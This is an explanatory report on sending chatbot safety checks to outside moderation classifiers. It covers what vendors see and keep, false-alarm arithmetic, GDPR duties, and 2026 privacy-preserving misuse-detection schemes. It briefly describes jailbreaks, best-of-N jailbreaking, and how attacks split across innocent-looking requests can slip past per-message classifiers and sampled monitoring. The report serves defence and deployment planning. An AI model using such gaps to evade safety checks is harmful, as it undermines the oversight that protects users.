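# Outsourcing AI content moderation to third-party classifiers: privacy, lock-in and shared failure

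## What does it mean to send a safety check to an outside classifier?

Content moderation means finding and dealing with material that a website, game or chatbot does not allow, such as threats or encouragement to self-harm. On large platforms, software checks content first, usually with a safety classifier, a model that takes text or images and returns a harm category, a score or a verdict. The deployer (the organisation that runs the product) can train and run this classifier itself, but many deployers instead send each message over the internet to a classifier on another company's servers and act on the result.

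In a chatbot, the classifier supplements what the chat model has learned about refusing. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs after release, and then track what happens, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an account of the International AI Safety Report. The filters are the easiest part for a deployer to outsource, because a filter needs only the text, not the model that produced it.

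### One message through a chatbot

Suppose the deployer of a tutoring chatbot for teenagers rents its chat model from one company and its safety classifier from another. A student asks the chatbot how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. The student could be working on a chemistry worksheet or may be in danger.

When a message reaches the deployer's server, the server sends a copy to the classifier company and waits for an answer before passing the message on. This is the first time the content leaves the deployer's machines. The deployer can use the answer to block or allow the message. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model for inputs, also lists routing, logging, escalation and additional review as options.

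If the message passes, the server sends it to the chat model, usually with the earlier conversation and the deployer's own instructions. The model company would receive this content even if the product had no moderation, so for this deployer the outside classifier adds one more recipient. A deployer that runs its own chat model gives up much more privacy by sending every message out for checking, because those messages would otherwise stay in-house.

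*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that an input guard never receives what the model writes. The reply needs its own check because harm can enter during generation. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) may have slipped past the first check, or the reply to a harmless request may have drifted into operational detail. So the server sends the reply out too, often with the student's question for context, and content leaves a third time.

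Chatbots normally show text as the model produces it, but OpenAI returns moderation scores for a streamed reply only when the whole reply is finished, so a deployer has to hold the text back until then or show it unchecked. HaloGuard 2.0 gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of being unsafe, which lets the deployer cut a reply off partway. Lenin and colleagues report that this takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply, with 64 replies running at once on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

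The deployer then shows the reply, blocks it or holds it for human review. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". People take the cases that software handles badly. The gaming platform Roblox (2025), for example, keeps human staff for rare cases, complex investigations and appeals. If the reviewers work for a contractor, the flagged conversation leaves the deployer's machines a fourth time, and flagged conversations are likely to be among the most sensitive. Logs can spread the same text further. UC San Diego's *Safety and security* guide for its campus developers recommends logging the decision without the sensitive input.

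Agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email or databases, add more places to check. Microsoft offers four checkpoints for agents built on its platform: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The tool's response might contain text the user didn't type, such as a customer record or a long email thread.

Some harms only become clear across several messages. The open-source safety organisation ROOST explains that in child grooming, no single message may be enough to act on. Roblox's tool Sentinel adds up weak signals across a user's recent communications and passes the pattern to a safety team. An outside company doing this would need to receive or store that message history.

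### Scores, thresholds and errors

OpenAI's hosted classifier, omni-moderation, covers 13 categories, from harassment to graphic violence. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns one overall flag, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. The student's question would get separate scores for self-harm, violence, and each of the other categories. A deployer that wants more control than the ready-made flags give can set its own threshold, the score above which it blocks content or sends it for review. It may have to adjust that threshold later, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating.

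Microsoft's filter assigns content one of four severity levels (safe, low, medium or high) rather than a continuous score, and the deployer chooses the level at which filtering starts. According to Microsoft, the default for its model catalogue is medium for text models and low for image models. Starting at low is the strictest choice because it also filters medium and high content, though Microsoft mislabels it "least restrictive" in its guardrails overview.

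A lower threshold means fewer misses (harmful content let through) and more false alarms (harmless content flagged). Some false alarms are hard to avoid at any threshold. For example, OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the model is refusing to do.

How much false alarms matter depends heavily on how rare harmful content is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the classifier misses 10% of the harmful messages and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones.

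| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

This classifier is right about roughly 98% of messages, but only 90 of its 288 flags (31%) are correct. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on harmless messages produces more false flags than correct ones.

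Harmful messages can be far rarer in real traffic. Roblox reported that its users uploaded about a trillion pieces of content between February and December 2024, and that it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of them. That figure leaves out violations Roblox missed and combines chat with voice and images, so the true rate for chat alone could be different. But if one message in 10,000 is harmful, the same imaginary classifier would catch 90 of the 100 harmful messages in a million and raise 19,998 false alarms, so only about one flag in 220 would be correct. On the 6.1 billion chat messages that Roblox handles in a day, a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 120 million wrong flags, more than any team of reviewers could read.

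One option is to check content twice. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss little, then has a slower reasoning model review whatever they flag, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

### Fixed categories and written policies

Omni-moderation is a fixed-category classifier. Its makers labelled examples under a policy and trained the model on them. The model doesn't receive the policy itself, but learns an approximation of it from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. Such a model can be accurate, fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means retraining it. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API, and adds that neither was designed for the long, complicated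 conversations people have with chatbots.

A policy-reading classifier takes the deployer's written policy and the content to judge, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in versions of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, which no general list of harms is likely to include, and revise it the same day. The tutoring company could write that questions about dangerous doses are acceptable in chemistry help, but that a conversation with any sign of personal distress must go to a person. With omni-moderation, the company could only set score thresholds for OpenAI's self-harm categories.

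The flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it works from the policy alone. It also concedes that the model takes so much time and computing power that it is difficult to run on all of a platform's content.

### Four places a classifier can run

How a classifier works and whose computers it runs on are separate choices. There are four common arrangements.

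A deployer can use a classifier that a separate vendor hosts and provides over the internet. UiPath, which sells tools for building office-automation agents, announced a harmful-content check in its *May 2026* (2026) release notes and said that the check uses Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service. A business that builds an agent with UiPath's tools can therefore depend on a Microsoft classifier without having chosen Microsoft as a supplier.

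A built-in filter is a classifier that a model provider or cloud applies to its own model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft applies one by default to the models it sells through Foundry, its platform for renting AI models, except audio models. Customers can adjust the severity settings but need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off. The filter uses classification models from Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind UiPath's check, so two products with different arrangements can share a classifier. OpenAI's option to return moderation scores with a generated reply is similar because one company runs both the model and the classifier, but the developer has to request the scores and do any blocking.

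The third arrangement is to rent an open-weight guard model, a safety classifier whose weights anyone can download, from a company that hosts it. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, offers the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The sample code on Groq's *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page sends Groq both the deployer's policy and the user's text. Amazon offers both sizes, according to AWS's *OpenAI* page for its Bedrock service. According to Vercel's *GPT OSS Safeguard 20B* page, customers can route requests across several hosting providers, which puts another company between the user and the model.

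Finally, a deployer can run a local classifier, on machines it controls. Roblox builds its own text filters and the system that serves them. One of these filters, which detects personal information, handles up to 370,000 requests a second.

An open-weight classifier lets a deployer check messages without sending them to anyone, but only if the deployer runs it on its own computers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives commands for doing this. A deployer that rents the same weights from Groq sends Groq every message it checks, much as it would with a closed classifier. The host also decides how long the service lasts. Groq's *Model Deprecation* page records that the company emailed users on 10 February 2026 about the withdrawal of Llama Guard 4, Meta's open-weight guard model, and shut it off on 5 March. That gave Groq's customers 23 days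 to move, though anyone with a downloaded copy could keep using the model.

A classifier's web address doesn't always show whose hardware it runs on. UC San Diego gives its developers one gateway to models that run on campus machines and others that run on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's clouds. A developer there calls gpt-oss-safeguard at a campus address, and can't tell from the address alone which of these it runs on.

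### Why deployers outsource

OpenAI's omni-moderation classifier is free up to a rate limit. Running a classifier in-house costs money and takes engineers' time, and the bill grows with traffic. Roblox, for example, had to move its personal-information filter to a new GPU system when the old one could no longer keep up. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning, a share few deployers could consider. This report compares prices at ordinary volumes later.

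A hosted service is also quick to set up, since calling a web service takes far less work than training a model. On its *Azure AI Content Safety* page, Microsoft advertises that customers need no machine-learning experience.

Labelled examples may be harder to get than the model itself. Training a fixed-category classifier takes thousands of high-quality examples. Roblox has several people label the same examples and treats agreement below 80% as a sign that the policy or the labellers' training may be confusing. A new product has no history of violations to label. A deployer who downloads an open model still needs examples to test it on, and ROOST observes that models have become easier to publish but such data has not.

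Legal duties can also push operators toward outside classifiers. California Legislature's *CA SB243*, in force since January 2026, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. A second statute, signed in September 2026, adds a duty for products that admit children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that from July 2027, an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Neither law requires operators to buy a classifier, but an operator handling thousands of conversations at once needs some automatic way to notice the dangerous ones, and a ready-made self-harm category is an obvious place to start. The pressure probably falls hardest on small companies. According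 to the California Assembly's analysis of the second bill, the American Innovators Network objected that it imposes disproportionate costs on startups, which are also the firms least likely to have a moderation team.

A deployer takes on three risks in exchange for these savings. The first is data exposure, because users' messages go to a company they may never have heard of, which keeps the messages for as long as its terms allow. The second is lock-in, because thresholds and tests built around one supplier's scores may not work with another's, and a supplier can withdraw its product, as Google is doing with Perspective API. The third is shared failure, because many products rely on the same few classifiers and a single outage or blind spot affects all of them.

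## What does an outside moderation service see, and what does it keep?

The provider always receives the message, because a moderation request has to contain the content to be judged. When the student using the tutoring chatbot asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous, the provider gets the question word for word, along with any name, school or phone number the student typed. What else the provider gets depends on the deployer and the service.

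### What a request exposes

Many services accept the surrounding conversation as well, because "I'm doing it tonight" means something different after a message about pills than after one about homework. In Google's technical definition of Perspective API, requests have an optional context field, which a deployer can fill with an article and the comment that a post replies to, or with a list of earlier messages. A forum can therefore send several other people's words along with one person's post, and may send the same words many times in a long thread. According to Data Phoenix, the French model developer Mistral AI launched its moderation service with one endpoint (a web address for a particular kind of request) for raw text and another for conversations.

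Google's other moderation product, Model Armor, screens prompts and replies for AI applications. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that it inspects each prompt or reply separately and doesn't track the conversation. This exposes less data, but makes it poorly suited to detecting harms such as grooming that only show across several messages. Model Armor can also screen documents, including PDFs, Word files and spreadsheets, so a single request may contain far more data than a chat message.

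Agents also increase the amount of text a moderation service sees. When a deployer requests moderation scores along with a generated reply, OpenAI checks the arguments an agent passes to its tools and the results the tools return, if these appear in the conversation. In this case, though, OpenAI's chat model has already received the same text.

The connection gives the provider some information. An API key, the code that a program sends to prove which customer it belongs to, identifies the deployer. The provider also sees the network address of the device that calls the classifier, which is either the deployer's server or, if an app calls the classifier directly, the student's phone. Perspective's format adds optional identifiers for a community and a session, and the session identifier links related requests. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and similar records as "system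 data", separate from customer content, and its controls over where content stays don't apply to them. Removing names and account numbers gives only limited protection, because people identify themselves in what they write.

The classifier creates new information when it produces a verdict. OpenAI's self-harm/intent category covers content where the speaker "expresses that they are engaging or intend to engage" in self-harm. A score of 0.91 in that category amounts to a claim about the student's state of mind, and the student may never learn of it. Mistral's original nine categories included health, finance, law and personally identifying information, so even a flag on innocent content can reveal what sort of private matter a person was discussing.

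This is the main reason a moderation stream can be more sensitive than ordinary traffic with the same words. Someone who stole a million chat messages would have to search them for people in distress, but someone who also had the scores could sort the messages by score. Many of the people at the top of the sorted list might be there by mistake. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 198 of the 288 flags were false alarms, and a leak of the flags would attach a damaging label to the sender of each of those 198 messages.

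Some deployers might run a lightweight check of their own and send the vendor only the doubtful messages. The vendor would then receive far less text, but nearly all of it would concern the subjects people least want strangers to read about.

Content can also be kept longer if it is flagged. When ISMS Copilot, an AI assistant for security-compliance work, finds nothing wrong with a message during moderation, it keeps only metadata and scores, for 30 days. When a message is flagged, the company stores the full text for a year and includes it in alerts to its administrators, even if the user has switched on the Advanced Data Protection setting. This is one company's rule, and ISMS Copilot is a deployer rather than a moderation vendor. But most deployers would have a similar motive to keep flagged messages, since they may need them later for an appeal or an investigation.

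A vendor with many customers could in principle match one person's writing across several products. Where California's privacy law applies, Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), part of its contract with business customers, forbids combining their personal data with data from other sources, except as the law permits.

### What providers put in writing

The providers' published terms vary in age. OpenAI's page on data controls has no date but mentions a service that closed on 24 September 2026, so it is recent. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* is also undated, and Microsoft may have replaced it since. Microsoft's equivalent page for the filter built into Foundry has a change log that ends in October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, describes arrangements that run to the end of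 2026. Google's Model Armor overview and Google Cloud's *Data residency and endpoints* are undated.

Mistral's terms are spread over the addendum, which took effect in March 2026, Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) and an undated guide, Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*. Google's definition of Perspective dates from March 2020. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, gives 31 December 2026 as the product's last day in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

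| Service | Training on content | Retention | Human review | Region | Exceptions and options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation endpoint (2026) | No, unless the customer opts in | None | None stated for this endpoint | Eligible for regional storage; regional processing in fewer places | Legal duties; protecting the service or other people |
| OpenAI, text generation (2026) | No, unless the customer opts in | Logs for up to 30 days; some features store more | Possible for flagged content | As above | Zero data retention with approval; suspected child abuse images stay for manual review |
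| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety (undated) | No | No inputs stored "in the model"; custom blocklists stay until deleted | Only samples the customer volunteers | The region the customer chose | Customer can withdraw samples |
| Microsoft, Foundry models with built-in filter (October 2025) | Not without permission | Abuse monitoring may store samples | Microsoft employees, for suspected abuse | Chosen geography, or wider for "Global" and "DataZone" deployments | Customers with approval can turn off storage for human review |
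| AWS, Bedrock and its Guardrails filter (2026) | Not for base models | Varies by chat model, up to 30 days; no separate period given for Guardrails | Possible for some flagged traffic | May cross regions within one geography | Apparent child abuse images |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor (undated) | Not stated | None unless the customer turns on logging | Not stated | Guaranteed in some regions only | Customer sets what to log and for how long |
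| Mistral AI, moderation (2025–2026) | No, on paid APIs | Apparently 30 days | Not stated | Prefers EU suppliers; transfers possible | Zero data retention on request |
| Google, Perspective (2020) | Corrections that customers submit | May store comments for debugging | Not stated | Not stated | Customer can set "doNotStore" |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint has some of the most protective terms in the table. The company lists no training use, no abuse-monitoring logs and no stored state for it. But the company also states on the same page that it creates abuse-monitoring logs by default "for all API feature usage". The entry for the moderation endpoint is more specific, so it is probably the better guide. A deployer with sensitive traffic should still ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it keeps no such logs for the endpoint.

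OpenAI doesn't state a retention period for moderation scores that a deployer requests inside a generation call. They probably fall under the call's 30-day retention period, because its logs can contain prompts, responses and "classifier outputs". In the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for generating text, the scores are also part of the response data, which OpenAI stores for at least 30 days unless the deployer turns storage off. A deployer could keep the scores out of the stored response by making a separate moderation call, but the text would still go into the generation logs. The moderation endpoint's terms therefore help most when the deployer's chat model runs somewhere other than OpenAI.

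Much of the retention in the table comes from providers monitoring their own chat models for abuse, not from the classifiers. In Foundry, Microsoft runs an abuse-monitoring system alongside the built-in filter. It looks for recurring misuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and replies for review. AI models review the sample first, without storing it. If a person needs to review it, Microsoft stores the text where authorised employees can query it. For deployments in the European Economic Area (EEA), those employees work in the EEA. Customers approved to turn this storage off can confirm that it is off by checking the ContentLogging setting.

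Amazon's retention rules depend on the chat model. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review flagged traffic. AWS exempts both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard from the rule for OpenAI models, so a deployer that rents only this guard model from Amazon avoids that retention.

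Under its privacy policy, Mistral AI keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 rolling days to monitor abuse, with exceptions for "specific APIs". Customers can request zero data retention for its moderation endpoints, which implies that the 30 days apply otherwise. But the policy doesn't cover businesses that use Mistral's products to process personal data, and those are the likely buyers of a moderation service. They are covered by an addendum that sets the retention period as "the duration of the Agreement", so a deployer that wants a firm, shorter limit would need to ask for one.

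Microsoft promises that Content Safety stores no input text or images "in the model during detection". Read literally, this covers storage in the classifier but doesn't rule out a separate log file. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the same product makes a broader promise that it doesn't store user data "after the translation process". Content Safety doesn't translate anything, so Microsoft seems to have copied the sentence from another product's page.

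Model Armor's default is clearer. Google Cloud processes content in memory and discards it after the analysis, unless the customer turns on logging. However, Google also recommends that new customers start in a mode that reports violations without blocking them, which is useless without logging. One setting in Google Cloud's *Configure logging* records the full content of prompts and replies, so a deployer that follows the advice can easily end up storing its users' messages. The deployer controls those logs and can delete them, but has to remember to do so.

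By default, Google may store comments sent to Perspective, along with their context, for debugging. The deployer can prevent this by setting doNotStore in the request, but a developer who copied a minimal example without looking up the optional fields would have left storage on.

Promises about region also need careful reading, because some cover where data is stored but not where it is processed. Google guarantees that Model Armor will process content within the chosen jurisdiction in the EU, the United States, India, Singapore and Toronto. In its UK, Japanese, South Korean and Australian regions, it guarantees only that data at rest will stay in the region. Since Model Armor doesn't store messages, that guarantee covers the customer's filter settings but not the messages. OpenAI offers regional storage in ten places but regional processing only in the United States, Europe and the United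 Arab Emirates. In Bedrock, AWS may move prompts to other regions within the same geography if a customer lets Guardrails process them across regions.

Zero data retention usually requires the vendor's approval. OpenAI directs applicants to its sales team, and Mistral AI asks for a "legitimate reason" and may refuse. A large customer with a lawyer and an account manager will find this easier than a startup, even if the startup's users are teenagers writing about self-harm. A later section covers some newer arrangements that let a provider monitor for abuse without its staff reading the content.

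### What written terms cannot rule out

Nearly all these promises have exceptions. OpenAI may keep abuse-monitoring logs beyond 30 days if the law requires it or if it is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm. It scans images sent to its text-generation and image endpoints, and if its classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention. It can also, with written notice, withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep flagged content and have people read it.

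A court can also override a vendor's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and on 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to start preserving logs of its models' output (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). The order covered paying API customers, although neither they nor their users had any part in the dispute. OpenAI would previously have deleted these customers' outputs after 30 days.

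According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered API customers, except those who used zero-data-retention endpoints under an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI was fighting the order and had an interest in calling the demand sweeping and unnecessary, but it had little reason to misstate which customers the order covered.

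OpenAI didn't explain there how it treated the moderation endpoint. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* quotes the order as requiring OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". If OpenAI never logs moderation requests, it would have none to preserve under such an order. But by OpenAI's own description, the order affected deployers without a zero-retention agreement, and they couldn't have told from the published terms whether it covered their moderation requests.

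OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. It still holds some data from April to September 2025, in a system that only a small legal and security team can access. That data excludes anything from the EEA, Switzerland or the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The data starts in April, a month before the order, as one would expect if the order froze logs that were already up to 30 days old.

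Stored data can also end up with the other side in a lawsuit. In its case against OpenAI, the New York Times first sought 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations and later 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company lost its appeal over the 20 million and complied, after removing or masking personal details and restricting how the Times could copy them. The case involved ChatGPT conversations rather than moderation requests, but deployers can still learn from it that a promise to delete data in 30 days is much weaker protection than never storing it.

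There appears to be no public record of message content leaking from a moderation API. This is only weak evidence that no leak has happened, because a company that reports a breach may describe the kind of data it lost without naming the product the data came from.

The closest well-documented case involves a different kind of supplier, so it is only an analogy. In September 2025, intruders got into the customer-support system of Discord, a chat platform. They took names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages and attachments sent to the support team, photos of identity documents, and partial card details, according to ThaiCERT's *Discord Discloses Data Breach After Hackers Stole Information from Customer Support System* (2025). Discord said about 70,000 users had photos of their identity documents exposed. The attackers claimed 2.1 million, which Discord disputed and described as part of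 an extortion attempt.

Discord said the breach was of a contractor, 5CA, and not of Discord (Fortune, 2026). 5CA denied that its systems were compromised (BeyondMachines, 2025). Discord's *Notice of Data Incident*, a letter to affected users, attributes the breach to "a compromised vendor device".

A classifier doesn't need anyone's passport, so a breach at a moderation vendor would expose different data from the Discord breach, but the victims could be similar. Discord said the breach affected people who had contacted Customer Support or its Trust and Safety team, which handles matters such as abuse reports. A contractor that reviews flagged messages for a chatbot would hold the same kind of file, containing conversations that software had already picked out as troubling. A vendor that discards text as soon as it returns a score would have much less to steal, though an intruder could still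 copy messages as they passed through.

The vendor's suppliers add to the number of companies involved. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt incoming requests for its US and European regional addresses, so that decryption happens in the region. A deployer that uses OpenAI's European address to keep messages in Europe therefore also relies on Cloudflare. The UiPath customer from the previous section, whose agents depend on Microsoft's classifier, has a longer chain of suppliers. Mistral AI publishes a list of its sub-processors (companies that handle customer data on its behalf) and emails changes to customers who subscribe. Customers have ten days to object to a new sub-processor, and can object only on data-protection grounds. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract.

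Vendors also change their terms. A deployer that checked them only when it signed up may be relying on terms that no longer apply. Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024) records that in May 2024 Mistral began keeping API users' prompts and outputs for 30 days to monitor abuse. Under one of its programmes, AWS gives eligible Bedrock customers zero data retention for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026, after which it will keep all their traffic for those models for up to 30 days. Mistral's March 2026 addendum is out of date, since ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a version that took effect on 27 July.

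### Duties under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a moderation service, the deployer is normally the controller and the vendor the processor. The GDPR requires a contract between them that binds the processor to the controller's instructions and covers matters such as security, sub-processors, audits and deletion. The deployer keeps its own responsibilities, including telling users what happens to their messages, having a lawful reason to process them, and answering anyone who asks for a copy of their data.

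Under Mistral AI's March 2026 addendum, the customer is the controller and is responsible for notices and consents. If one of the customer's users writes to Mistral to exercise a legal right, Mistral passes the request on to the customer.

The addendum also makes Mistral a controller for some purposes, including automated moderation and abuse monitoring to enforce its own agreement, although zero data retention switches off the monitoring on its APIs. If the tutoring company used Mistral's classifier, Mistral would process the student's question as the company's processor to produce a score, and could process the same question as a controller to check whether the company was breaking Mistral's rules. The company has no say over the second use except through zero data retention, but it should probably tell its users about it. Microsoft takes a simpler position for many of the models it hosts,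 describing itself in *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* as the data processor for prompts and outputs.

The hardest part is special-category data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. It includes information about a person's health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A high self-harm score attached to an identifiable student is very plausibly health data. The case is weaker for a score of 0.02, because all it suggests about the student's health is that nothing is wrong.

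Mistral's classifier launched with categories for self-harm and health, yet the description of processing in the company's addendum lists special categories of personal data as "None". Mistral probably uses one standard form for all its products, but a deployer that signs it has a contract describing less sensitive data than it will send. The deployer should get that line corrected before sending anything.

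ISMS Copilot justifies keeping flagged messages on the ground of legitimate interest, a general-purpose legal basis that lets a company weigh its own needs against its users' privacy. For special-category data, the deployer also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent, which is awkward to obtain from a teenager who has just typed an alarming message. A deployer handling such data would do better to settle its legal basis before launch, probably with a formal assessment of the privacy risks.

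Customers can send data from the EEA to countries whose laws the European Commission recognises as adequate. Transfers to other countries generally need safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Mistral's customers authorise both kinds of transfer when they accept the addendum. Processing data in Europe avoids some of the difficulty, but OpenAI offers its European region only to customers with one of its restricted-retention arrangements, which a small deployer would need approval to get.

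In principle, a controller can also check what its processor does. Mistral will supply documents on request, and a customer who isn't satisfied with them may hold one on-site audit a year, with 90 days' notice and an independent auditor whom both sides choose. The customer pays for the audit, and the findings are confidential to Mistral. Few small deployers will do this, so in practice they depend on the vendor's word that it has deleted their users' messages.

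## Can content be checked without showing it to the provider?

Deleting messages immediately protects the people who wrote them, but it also destroys evidence of misuse that is visible only across many messages. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question could come from a network engineer doing their job, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

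A provider that wants to connect those conversations has to keep something from the first one. Hospitals, banks and law firms often can't allow that, because strict rules govern who may see patient records or privileged legal material. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave competing answers to this problem. Their schemes look for misuse of the companies' own chat models and don't moderate a deployer's product, but an outside moderation provider would face the same problem if it tried to detect grooming across weeks of messages.

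### The dispute over 30 days of logs

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and replies for its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Businesses that had zero data retention had to turn storage on if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5. The threats Anthropic cited included espionage, extortion campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rephrases the same request hundreds of times to find a version that gets past the safeguards. One variation looks like an odd request, and the attack is only obvious when several hundred are viewed together.

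By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If automated systems flag it, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and every access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

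The same article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private test questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had written that the rule posed "real risks to our business success" but was essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

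OpenAI made its counter-offer on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company promised to keep zero data retention available to eligible API customers and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

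Anthropic softened its rule on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Under its new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen login details. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer has to turn on each one it wants.

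OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's documentation now includes it. Anthropic has also been admitting customers to its scheme in phases, and its sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, gave fall as the target for broad availability. In the meantime, customers Anthropic has notified can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, while the 30-day rule still applies to everyone else who wants those models.

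Anthropic and OpenAI now agree on more than their announcements suggest. The Stack points out that Anthropic's new scheme still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. According to Gogia, Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. By September, Anthropic was offering something close to OpenAI's arrangement.

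A customer that keeps the data also takes on the work of monitoring it. Anthropic charges nothing for its scheme, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing, reading, writing and transferring the logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm also has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank already employs people to do this, but the startup behind a tutoring chatbot probably doesn't.

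### How Private Safety Processing works

Private Safety Processing adds a second stage to the automated checks that examine each interaction separately under ordinary zero data retention. A customer's request still reaches OpenAI's model in readable form.

According to Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, if a safety classifier flags an interaction or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location, but no copy.

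Automated systems then examine related records together, which requires decrypting them. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key can't open a record alone, so the customer should be able to cut off access by withdrawing its key.

When the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity, and uses these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. To appeal, the customer can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content.

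Appeals are the weakest point for privacy, because a customer that OpenAI has wrongly accused may have to show OpenAI the text it was trying to keep private. This could happen fairly often. Serious misuse is rare, so most flags for it may be false alarms.

The sampling rule also matters because, if Convective's description is complete, the system doesn't store interactions that the classifier passes and the sampling rule skips. Houze's attacker asks two questions that each look innocent, so the classifier might refer neither. If the system then sampled one interaction in ten at random, it would store both questions only one time in a hundred. OpenAI could make up for this with a classifier that refers anything faintly suspicious, though customers would then have to store more.

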